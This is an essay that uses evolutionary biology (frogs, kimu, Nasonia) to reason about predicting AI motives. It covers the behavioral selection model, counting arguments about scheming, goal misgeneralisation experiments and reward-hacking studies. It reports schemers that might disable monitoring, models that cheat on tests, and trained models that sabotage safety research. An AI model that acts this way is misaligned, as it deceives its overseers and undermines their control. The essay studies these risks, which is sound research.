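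Many specialists in the mathematics of population genetics deny that natural selection optimises fitness in any useful sense. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, replies that they have usually asked whether the average fitness of a population always rises. Biologists who study behaviour mean instead that an individual's traits are the best of those open to it. Grafen writes this as choosing a trait φ from a set Φ to maximise its fitness, f(φ). The set depends on what mutations can produce and which events an animal can respond to, so we need to know something about the mechanism before we can say which behaviour is best. The modellers who expected *Nasonia* mothers to lay fewer sons after mating with a brother had probably included a response that the wasps could not make.

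Much of what an animal does depends on what it has learned, which raises a further problem. The usual models assume that an animal's way of learning doesn't stop it from finding the best behaviour. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013), in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, named this assumption the behavioral gambit and argued that it is sometimes wrong. They recommend treating the mechanism, rather than the behaviour it produces, as the target of selection. McNamara and Houston (2009), in *Integrating function and mechanism*, had already urged biologists to study how decision mechanisms evolve.

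To follow this advice, a modeller chooses a set of fairly simple rules that an animal might use and describes the varied conditions in which its ancestors lived. She then calculates which rule would have left the most offspring across all those conditions. Finally, she works out what that rule does in the situation she wants to predict, where it may do badly despite being the best overall.

*The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes a case in which reasoning from purpose alone seems to give the wrong prediction. Birds, insects and fish choosing between two sources of food prefer the one that rewarded them when they were hungry, even if the other is just as good. In some experiments, they preferred it even when the other was better. Anyone who reasoned only that foraging is for getting food efficiently would have expected them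 to take the better source.

Computer simulations of evolution suggest why animals might have such a preference. Suppose that conditions change slowly between rich and poor, that different foods are best in each, and that an animal can't tell directly which conditions it is in. If it is hungry, conditions are probably poor, and a wrong choice is then especially dangerous. A rule that gives extra weight to food found when hungry will therefore do well on average. In a laboratory, however, the experimenter decides when the animal is hungry, so its hunger isn't evidence about which food to choose.

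This explanation is plausible, but the modellers devised it for a preference that other scientists had already observed. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that another explanation may fit such a bias equally well, and they say models should also yield new predictions. They expect some biases to be stronger in species that depend on tightly clustered, short-lived supplies of fruit or nectar than in grazing animals.

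They also discuss successive contrast effects, in which an animal's response to its present conditions depends on whether earlier conditions were better or worse. Researchers have found these effects in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. One explanation is that these species faced different problems, so selection favoured different rules. Another is that they inherited different nervous systems from their ancestors. If so, a forecaster estimating P(Mᵢ | F) needs to know an animal's ancestry as well as what its behaviour is for.

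### Which motives training favours

Frankenhuis and colleagues (2019) recommend that behavioural ecologists use reinforcement learning methods more, partly to study how simple rules perform in complex environments. AI researchers have meanwhile borrowed from evolutionary theory. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published the "behavioral selection model", a way to predict an AI system's motives from how its developers trained it.

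*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, restates the reasoning in terms of "cognitive patterns", parts of a system's internal processing that influence what it does. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others, depending on the actions they lead to. The forecaster draws a diagram of what those actions can cause. For example, an action might please the user, which might raise the reward, which might strengthen the pattern behind the action and so give it influence after release. She then identifies the patterns whose effects during training would do most to give them influence later. The hypothesis is that the system is more likely to end up with those patterns.

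The follow-up gives three prominent answers.

- Fitness-seekers want this later influence for its own sake, or want something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything, and seek influence because power will help them achieve it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives that brought success in training, such as flattering the user or writing the answers to the tests directly into a program.

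If only one way of behaving does best in training, the most successful pattern of each kind will behave that way, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. But they could act very differently after release. A schemer might try to disable the systems its developers use to monitor it, while a kludge might go on flattering people, a much less dangerous fault.

This distinction matters when a system cheats to get a high score, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The system might be seeking reward, but it might also be trying to look successful, to gain power later, or to do one of the narrow things that used to work. According to the follow-up, a consistent reward-seeker would become more dangerous as it became more capable, because it would have a reason to use any new way of getting reward, including manipulating people. A system with a patchwork of narrow drives is less likely to carry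 out a plan unlike anything it did in training.

The behavioral selection model gives a reason to take the reward-seeking hypothesis seriously, even though, as Turner points out, a system can learn from reward without coming to want it. In training that covers thousands of different tasks, a system that understood how each was scored and tried to score well could succeed at all of them, while a system with a narrow drive would succeed at only some. How far this favours reward-seeking depends on whether the system can work out how its developers score it.

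*From personas to intentions* warns that training might improve a model's results on safety tests without changing its underlying motives, and calls for evidence that can distinguish between competing hypotheses about those motives. The invented chatbot's thousand true answers were equally likely under all three hypotheses, so they could not distinguish between them.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes changing a system's situation when we can't be sure of its motives. Selection gave us hunger, which most people can now satisfy cheaply, and wanting food doesn't make someone dangerous if she can easily buy it. Similarly, an AI system with an unintended desire that takes little to satisfy is dangerous mainly when its best way of satisfying that desire is to get round its developers' control. Suppose the firm could ensure that a reward-seeking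 chatbot had nothing to gain from a false answer. The probability that its chatbot seeks reward would still be 0.1, but the chance that such a chatbot would tell the truth about the heater might rise from 0.10 to 0.95. That would raise the overall probability of a truthful answer from 0.595 to 0.68.

The follow-up acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves a good deal out. A system may change its motives by reflecting on them, and the follow-up allows that this might be the main influence on AI systems' motives. Systems that remember past tasks and communicate with one another may also develop something like a culture, as people have. Either process could change motives after training ends, and the longer a system runs in this way, the less we can infer from its training about its current mechanism.

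### Counting possible goals

Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges can do equally well in training, so we need some other way to estimate how likely each is. These estimates can greatly change a prediction. If the invented chatbot's probabilities had been 0.1 for the intended goal, 0.6 for the proxy and 0.3 for reward, the prediction for the heater question would have been 0.155 instead of 0.595, though the prediction for familiar questions would still have been 0.98.

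In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed what he called counting arguments. The basic argument is that a system that does well in training without scheming must have a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because any such goal gives it a reason to do well in training so that it can pursue the goal later. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a weaker, "hazy" version. On this version, there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so unless we have some reason to think training will avoid them, we should give the possibility "substantive weight".

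Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered that an argument of the same form leads to a conclusion we know to be false. Their example is a network trained to add two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, but in the experiment they cite, the network trained on only 992 problems. Nearly all the rules that get those 992 right give arbitrary answers elsewhere, so a rule picked at random from them would have one chance in 19,999 of solving a given new problem. Yet networks trained this way do learn to solve new problems.

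Belrose and Pope also describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who looked for networks that had learned their training examples almost perfectly but were little better than chance on new ones. They found such networks, often close to the ones that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training reached a network that was 98.5 per cent accurate on new examples, although nearby networks were less than 53 per cent accurate. So training can reliably avoid a kind of network even when there are many of them.

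They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) explains this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

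- If we choose the line's two ends at random on the edge of the circle, the probability is 1/3. When one end is at a corner of the triangle, the other must fall on the third of the edge between the opposite corners.
- If we choose a random distance from the centre and draw the line at right angles to the radius there, the probability is 1/2, because the distance must be less than half the radius.
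- If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint must fall within a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area.

All three methods are random, so we can't answer the question until we know which one somebody will use to draw the line. Similarly, assuming that all goals are equally likely gives a different answer from assuming that all networks are equally likely, and training doesn't make all goals or all networks equally likely.

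One reply to Belrose and Pope's addition example is that we should count networks rather than rules, because training adjusts a network's parameters and many settings of the parameters can produce the same rule. Suppose that 100 binary digits describe a network completely. If a rule fixes 40 of them, the other 60 can take any value, so 2⁶⁰ networks follow that rule. A more complicated rule that fixes 50 leaves only 2⁵⁰, so the simpler rule has 1,024 times as many networks. Ordinary addition is far simpler than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers, so counting networks could lead us to expect that a trained network will learn addition, as it does.

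Biologists use this kind of counting too. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* explains that some traits result from many more combinations of genes than others do. These traits tend to be simpler, and a combination picked at random is more likely to produce them. This helps explain why groups of proteins so often form symmetrical structures. Counting is reasonable here because mutation produces new combinations of genes roughly at random.

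So the addition example doesn't discredit every counting argument. But if we give simpler models more weight in the count, it is no longer obvious that schemers predominate. A schemer can have a very simple goal, since almost any will do, but it needs extra computation to decide when to deceive people and to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one defender of counting arguments concedes that the argument provides negligible evidence unless we already assume a system capable of scheming.

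Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals at all. Counting would make more sense if a goal were a separate part of a system that training could replace without changing the rest, but they think training is unlikely to produce such an inefficient design. They argue that even when a system has an explicit objective, we can't infer that it will pursue that objective in every possible way. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes many plans, a second program estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. They doubt that it would ever choose to blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery, since the second program learned only what distinguished safe from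 risky plans in past records.

They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their objections to counting arguments do not justify so low a figure on their own, because removing one reason to expect scheming does not rule it out. The figure has to rest on their claims about what kinds of network training favours, which they set out only briefly.

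Carlsmith made a similar point in his reply. Suppose a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that Bob ate at one of them. Carlsmith would assign a high probability to Bob having eaten Chinese food. That probability shouldn't change much if we learn that Bob went golfing the week before, even though the town had ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. But Carlsmith agreed that learning Bob loved Mexican food would quickly outweigh the number of restaurants. He was keen to see comparable evidence about what training favours.

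The disagreement has narrowed since then. In comments under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, its writer accepts that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the counting is from how developers actually train systems. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common, because selection has often favoured legs. We don't know how hard it would be to find a training process that favours harmless goals as strongly.

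*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that pretraining on human writing, which comes before reinforcement learning, probably gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. A model can have the concept of honesty without being honest, but having it from the start makes the model's eventual goals more likely to involve it. This is a reason to give the intended goal a higher probability than it would get as one entry in a long list of possible goals. But human writing is also full of people telling others what they want to hear, so pretraining also makes it easier for a model to acquire the proxy goal of doing the same.

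## Whether a history of selection or training fixes a single purpose

A forecaster has to say what a thing is for before using that purpose to estimate how likely each mechanism is. The history of selection or training may support several answers. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of a frog.

A frog sits still until something small and dark moves past, then flicks out its tongue. Its ancestors fed this way, so selection favoured whatever in the frog's eye and brain detects such things. In their ponds, most small, dark, moving things were flies, and flies were food. We could therefore say that the detector is for detecting flies, for detecting food, or for detecting small, dark, moving things. All three descriptions fit every snap that caught an ancestor a fly.

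Suppose a lead pellet rolls past the frog, and the frog snaps at it. The detector has made a mistake if it is for detecting flies or food, but it has worked correctly if it is for detecting small, dark, moving things. The three descriptions also differ over a moving pellet of meat, which is food but not a fly, and a motionless fly, which is both food and a fly but isn't moving.

| What the detector is for | Snapping at a lead pellet | Snapping at a pellet of meat | Ignoring a fly that keeps still |
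|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting flies | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Detecting food | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
| Detecting small, dark, moving things | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Real frogs tend to do all three. Someone who thought the frog's purpose was to detect flies, and expected the frog to fulfil it, would have made three wrong predictions from a true account of how frogs evolved.

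In 1990, Fodor used the example of a frog snapping at flies to argue against philosophers who think that what a brain state represents depends on what parts of the brain are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that he assumed, for the sake of argument, that all the flies around the frog, and nothing else, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies would then have helped the frog's ancestors exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We could describe the function of the detector that triggers the snapping either way, so what the frog's brain state represents would depend on which description we chose.

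Sober had already suggested a way to separate properties that always go together. He imagined a toy in which balls fall through holes, and only the smallest, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but for being small rather than for being green, because a large green ball would have stayed at the top.

We can ask the same kind of question about the frog's ancestors, which would not have snapped at a fly that kept still. They would have snapped at something small, dark and moving that contained no food, but gained nothing. Being a fly mattered only through how the thing looked and what it contained. So Sober's test counts against flies, but it doesn't decide between food and appearance, because appearance explains why the frog snapped and food explains why snapping helped.

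Neander noticed that this problem arises even when the properties don't always go together, because a trait usually helps through a chain of effects. In her example, a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes lets their blood take up more oxygen. The antelopes can then live on higher ground, where they find richer summer pasture, stay healthier and have more young. Selection favoured the change because of the whole chain, so we could call any of these effects the function.

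### Food or appearance

Millikan answers by looking at how the frog uses the signal from its eye. The signal triggers the frog's prey-catching system, whose function is to get food. In the past, that system got food in its normal way only if there was food to catch when the signal occurred. Millikan therefore holds that the signal represents food, and that a frog snapping at a lead pellet has made a mistake.

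Critics reply that catching an infected fly would not have helped either, nor would catching a healthy one while a crow stood nearby. Millikan's account seems to imply that the signal means "uninfected food, with no crow about". She answers that the eye can't have the function of signalling anything so specific, because the light reaching it carried no information about infection or nearby crows.

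Neander starts from what the frog's eye responds to. Selection can favour a response only if some animals have it, and no frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value. She concludes that the eye's signal represents something small, dark and moving, so a frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has made no mistake. Frogs can still make mistakes on her account, as when one with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

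Neander's answer lets us better predict what the frog will do with the pellet, but only because it already includes what the eye responds to, which somebody had to learn by studying frogs. Millikan's answer is more useful over many generations. If lead pellets became common in ponds, we could expect selection to favour frogs that ignored them. Knowing only that the detector responds to small, dark, moving things would give us no reason to expect this.

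The philosopher Fred Dretske described a similar problem in certain sea bacteria that need water without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into the sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. If the tiny magnets are for finding water without oxygen, they have failed, but if they are for following the local magnetic field, they have worked. Only someone who assumed the second purpose would have predicted that the bacteria would swim up.

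### Whether anything settles the question

Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which single purpose a system has. His example is the coin tester in an American drinks machine, which accepts quarters. It also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck them from the same stock as quarters. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, then accepting them becomes its purpose and American quarters count as fakes, although nothing inside the device has changed. If the device instead reached Panama by accident, Dennett thinks there is no fact about which coin it was for on its first day there.

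He says the same about frogs and people. We interpret them by assuming they are well designed, and when two interpretations work equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

Millikan agrees that a function can be unclear, but doesn't think the unclarity extends so far that nothing has a definite purpose. Selection may pull a trait in two directions, as with a peacock's tail that has to impress peahens without making flight impossible. She also doubts that there is a principled way to say whether the frog's signal is about a fly, nourishment or particular proteins. But she warns against confusing a lack of evidence about what selection favoured with the absence of any fact about it.

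Forecasters can often ignore this dispute. All three descriptions of the detector lead us to expect a healthy frog to snap at a passing fly, so we can predict this without choosing between them. The choice matters only when the descriptions lead to different predictions, as with lead pellets, which are rare in ponds.

### The red flag

The philosopher Paul Pietroski argued in 1992 that a purpose can be a bad guide even when we know exactly why selection favoured a trait. He imagined animals called kimu, which could not see colours until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, where they can see the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only for that reason.

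On Millikan's account, the kimu's brain state represents a place without snorf, and nothing in their brains represents red. But if somebody plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join the crowd. The kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of them.

Millikan accepts what her account implies about the kimu. She distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. If the two had to be the same, she points out, a tortoise could not represent food as lying in a certain direction, since it can't see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price defends the verdict about the kimu by arguing that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see something red.

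It may be a better reason, but a forecaster needs to know the reason the kimu act on. Someone who thought they were avoiding snorf would expect them to stay away from the flag. Neander's account, which says the brain state represents red, gives the right forecast. The kimu are imaginary, but forecasters face the same difficulty with real plankton, which follow an experimenter's lamp whatever their daily movements are for.

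### The coin at the end of the level

Training can leave the same kind of doubt as selection. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it from the pixels on the screen. A network received a reward only for reaching the coin. It trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

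The researchers then put the coin in random places. The networks generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

The developers' intention and the formal objective were both about the coin, but training reinforced moving right, past obstacles, to where the coin was. This behaviour fits "get the coin" and "go right" equally well. It also fits "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. All 114 times a network reached the wall, the player went through and kept moving right.

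A single history of rewards had led two parts of the network to learn different proxies. The part that chose the moves had apparently learned to go right. The other part, called the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come and helps with training. Its estimates were highest when the player was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

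The networks still picked up many coins, because a player heading right will run into some of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a network trained in the same way that collected 59.13 per cent of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline player. The small difference may only mean that the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Anyone who judged the network by how often it collected the coin could easily have thought it was trying to collect coins.

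The coin is like the frog's food, and its position is like the frog's small, dark, moving things. If the coin had been elsewhere, going right would often have earned nothing, so the coin explains the reward. But the networks' moves depended on direction. Millikan's way of assigning purposes would probably make the coin the goal, while Neander's would probably make going right the goal. To apply Neander's approach, however, we would need to know what the networks respond to, which their training record did not show.

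Langosco and colleagues also found a case like that of the antelopes, where one step led to another. They rewarded a network for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When they tested the network with twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless, but it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

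In a further experiment, even the developers' stated purpose did not determine which behaviour was correct. They trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The developers had rewarded it for reaching something that was both yellow and a line, and nothing in the new maze was both. Whether going to the gem was a mistake depends on whether colour or shape should take priority, which the developers had not needed to decide.

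### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels made the networks much less likely to run past the coin, and raising the percentage reduced this further.

It may seem surprising that so few levels could make such a difference. Suppose that a player who always goes right never dies, and picks up 55 per cent of randomly placed coins by accident. If the coin is in a random place in a share ε of the levels, this player's average reward per level is

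10 × (1 − 0.45ε)

while a player who always goes to the coin gets 10. When ε is 0, the two do equally well, however many levels there are. When ε is 0.02, the player who goes right gets 9.91, which is less than 1 per cent worse. But over 100,000 levels, that player will miss about 900 coins, so training has about 900 occasions on which to favour the other behaviour.

A different kind of variety worked less well. Langosco and colleagues trained networks to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the networks went to the corner anyway. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. This helped, but the networks kept relying on location until the region was quite large. As long as the cheese was always near the corner, heading there was still a good way to find it.

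Training can also include the necessary information without giving it enough weight. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple game in which a player gains reward by collecting apples and loses reward when monsters attack. Shields protect the player but earn no reward. One network trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, so it collected fewer apples.

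During training, this network received rewards for eating apples but never for shields. But a player that preferred shields too strongly still did well in short games. Networks trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200.

Researchers designed most of these games to produce such failures, so we can't use the games to estimate how common the failures are. But Shah and colleagues found one in a system that other researchers had built for another purpose. The system's task was to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When they paired it with a partner that always went in the wrong order, it followed that partner too, although it could observe that its reward was falling.

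### Language models

Shah and colleagues also give an example with Gopher, a large language model. They prompted it with ten sample conversations in which a computer asked the user for the unknown values in an expression such as x + y − 3, then calculated the result. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it responded, "What's 6?" The samples were consistent both with requesting only the missing values and with always asking a question before answering.

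These samples appeared only in Gopher's instructions, and the researchers did not change its parameters. Later researchers produced a similar result by training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every reward went to a correct answer, but the models learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness. This also affected their performance on kinds of questions that were not in the training.

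Further training with the correct answers in varied positions reversed the change, but unevenly. So varied training can help even after a model has learned the wrong lesson, though it may not work equally well for every model or kind of question.

Researchers knew in advance that the letter A was a rival to the right answer, just as they knew that the coin was always on the right. Such rivals are harder to list when a model learns from long conversations or programming tasks. In these cases, developers have found they can change what a model learns by describing the task differently, even if they reward the same behaviour.

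### Asking for the wrong behaviour

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, start from training examples that contain behavior the developers don't want, such as writing programs that pass the given tests but fail on other inputs. They change the instructions in those examples to ask explicitly for such programs. A model trained on the changed examples is less likely to cheat when it later receives ordinary instructions. The instructions that were best at getting a model to misbehave before training also did the most to prevent misbehavior after training.

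*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, exploited a flaw in the task's scoring nearly 100 per cent of the time during training when their instructions described the flaw. When the researchers removed those instructions, the cheating almost disappeared.

Changing how a task is described during training can also affect behaviour that has little to do with the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained language models at the AI company Anthropic on programming tasks where cheating earned rewards. The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research. When the researchers repeated the training with a line in the instructions that presented cheating as acceptable, the models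 still cheated over 99 per cent of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

A plausible explanation is that the new line allows a different tendency to produce the same conduct. If nobody has asked for cheating, a model that does what people want won't cheat, so rewards for cheating strengthen some other tendency, perhaps a general disregard for what people want. If the instructions invite cheating, a cooperative model will also cheat and earn the same reward. Training could still strengthen the harmful tendency, but it no longer has to make the model less cooperative.

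A list of the rewarded actions therefore omits much of what determines which tendencies training strengthens. The same cheating can strengthen different tendencies in different circumstances. Even honest answers can strengthen a tendency to cheat, as they did in the experiment by Turner and his colleagues.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues showing that this method gives only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning. It also cites Riché and Warncke, who think part of the effect comes from using any fixed instruction throughout training. A model might associate what it has learned with those words, whatever they mean, and show it less when they are absent. If so, the drop in cheating would be weaker evidence that the model had understood the task as doing what people ask.

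Another finding it describes supports the same conclusion. Statements that resemble the training instruction can bring back the misbehaviour, even if they mean the opposite. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports state that the company nevertheless used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### What more varied training can settle

More varied training narrows the possible purposes when it includes situations in which they lead to different behaviour, and when the developers reward only the behaviour they want. The number of different situations matters much less. The networks trained on CoinRun's 100,000 layouts learned to deal with many obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so seeking the coin and seeking the end led to the same behaviour. Moving the coin in 2,000 of those levels made the two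 lead to different behaviour.

The same was true of MacDiarmid and colleagues' attempts to correct the models that had learned to misbehave. Safety training with ordinary chat conversations made the models behave well in similar conversations, but they still misbehaved when carrying out longer tasks on their own. More varied safety training worked better.

Developers have to know which rival purposes they want to rule out before they can choose the right situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere, and proves that training in such cases may result in goal misgeneralisation. The proof doesn't show how likely this is, which depends on how probable each mechanism was to begin with. But some ambiguity will always remain after finite training,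 since we can invent goals that differ only in situations the system has not yet met.

Some of those situations may arise only because the system has become more capable. Shah and colleagues describe a network that earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the network was bad at chopping, chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience didn't distinguish chopping as fast as possible from chopping sustainably. Once it was good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, it did so, and it went through a long period with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the network still destroyed them all and had no chance to learn from the mistake.

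More varied situations also can't separate two purposes that always earn the same reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions an experiment in which feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. If evaluators can't recognise a persuasive mistake, having them score answers on more subjects won't help. They would need a better way to check answers, so that true ones and merely convincing ones no longer got the same score.

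## How much individuals with the same purpose differ

Systems of the same kind may behave differently even when selection or training has given them all one definite purpose. Someone who knows only that purpose has to make the same prediction for all of them in a given situation, so if they behave differently, the prediction will be wrong for some.

Suppose she forecasts a number f, such as how many minutes a male dung fly will mate for. Individual times x vary around an average μ with variance σ², which is the average squared distance of individual times from μ. Her own average squared error is then

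E[(x − f)²] = (μ − f)² + σ²

The first term is the square of her error in predicting the average, and the second is the variance among the flies. Parker's model gave 42 minutes and the flies averaged about 36, so the first term is about 6², or 36. If individual times had a standard deviation of 10 minutes (an invented figure), the second term would be 100, and her typical error would be the square root of 136, or about 11.7 minutes. Even if she had predicted the average exactly, her typical error would still be 10 minutes.

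A theory can closely predict the average for a group of flies and still predict a single fly poorly if the flies differ widely. When the members of a group hardly differ, as with healthy people's body temperatures, a good forecast of the average is also a good forecast for each member.

### How much of the variation biologists explain

Biologists often report what share of the variance some factor explains. If predicting from body size halves the average squared error compared with always guessing the average, then size explains half the variance. Møller and Jennions (2002), in *How much variance can be explained by ecologists and evolutionary biologists?*, combined 43 earlier surveys, each of which combined many studies. On average, the main factor of interest explained 2.51 to 5.42 per cent of the variance, depending on the method of calculation. The share was largest in physiological ecology,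 which studies how organisms' bodies cope with their surroundings, and smallest in evolutionary studies.

Factors that explain such small shares of the variance are little help in predicting what one animal will do. The average correlation was at most about 0.19, or 3.7 per cent of the variance. If predicting the average for every animal is typically off by 10 minutes, using a factor with that correlation reduces the typical error to about 9.8 minutes (10 × √(1 − 0.037)).

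Other ecologists thought this made their field look much worse than it was. Peek, Leffler and colleagues (2003), in *How Much Variance is Explained by Ecologists?*, argued that Møller and Jennions had really measured whether single factors have the same effect everywhere. One of the 43 surveys, for example, covered the effect of extra carbon dioxide on plants ranging from conifers to tropical trees. Peek and colleagues instead estimated how much variance the whole statistical model left unexplained within each of 181 studies. Their estimate was between 45 and 63 per cent, so the models explained roughly half.

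That is a fairer measure of how well a biologist understands one species in one place, but it probably overstates how well she could predict a new animal. A statistical model fits the data it was built on a little too well, and adding even irrelevant factors increases the share of the variance it appears to explain. The median sample size in these studies was 25. At that size, five irrelevant measurements would on average appear to explain about 21 per cent (5/24) of the variance. Peek and colleagues gave larger analyses more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

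Neither result measures how well purpose predicts behaviour. Many of the factors, such as carbon dioxide, were not purposes. More importantly, a forecast that is the same for every member can't explain how members differ, however accurate it is. Knowing that hearts are for pumping doesn't explain why two people's pulse rates differ, but it is a good reason to expect both hearts to still be beating in a minute. Where strong selection has removed nearly all the variation in a trait, biologists have little reason to study how individuals differ in it.

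The two surveys show that individuals usually still differ a good deal after a biologist accounts for the factor she thought most important. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, and some comes from genes, past experience and chance. Even Werren's calculation for *Nasonia*, which used each mother's own circumstances, left individual broods scattered around the predicted curve.

### A hundred copies of BERT

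It is hard to find out how much two animals with the same genes and upbringing would differ. AI researchers can run a similar experiment by training a network many times with the same data and objective, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices during training, such as the order of the examples.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting values of a small added component that produced the answer.

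Every copy was between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent accurate on new examples like those they were trained on. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the examples, and all 100 copies got 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong.

The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose a shortcut. A model could do well on the familiar examples by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made only from its words. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences with the subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent, with an average of 19. Neither the copies' purpose nor their scores on the familiar examples gave any reason to expect such a wide range.

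The copies behaved alike even on some unfamiliar sentences. When told that the senators were helped by the managers, nearly all of them concluded that the senators had helped the managers, and no copy was more than 4 per cent accurate on passive sentences like this. Someone who knew about the shortcut could have predicted these mistakes for every copy.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many parameter settings fit the training examples equally well, and that small random differences determine which of them a copy reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The copies that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words had settled in two separate regions of parameter settings. A network moving gradually from one region to the other would have to pass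 through settings that did worse on the training task.

### Newer experiments with seeds

BERT is a small model by today's standards, but researchers have found similar differences in more recent experiments. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. Given "The dog that can swim will bark," a model that moves the main auxiliary verb produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions fitted both rules, but the proportions of other sentences in the data favoured one rule or the other.

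When 90 per cent of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, most of the larger models applied it every time and some never did. Most of the smaller models, which had half as many layers, scored around 70 per cent because they applied neither rule consistently.

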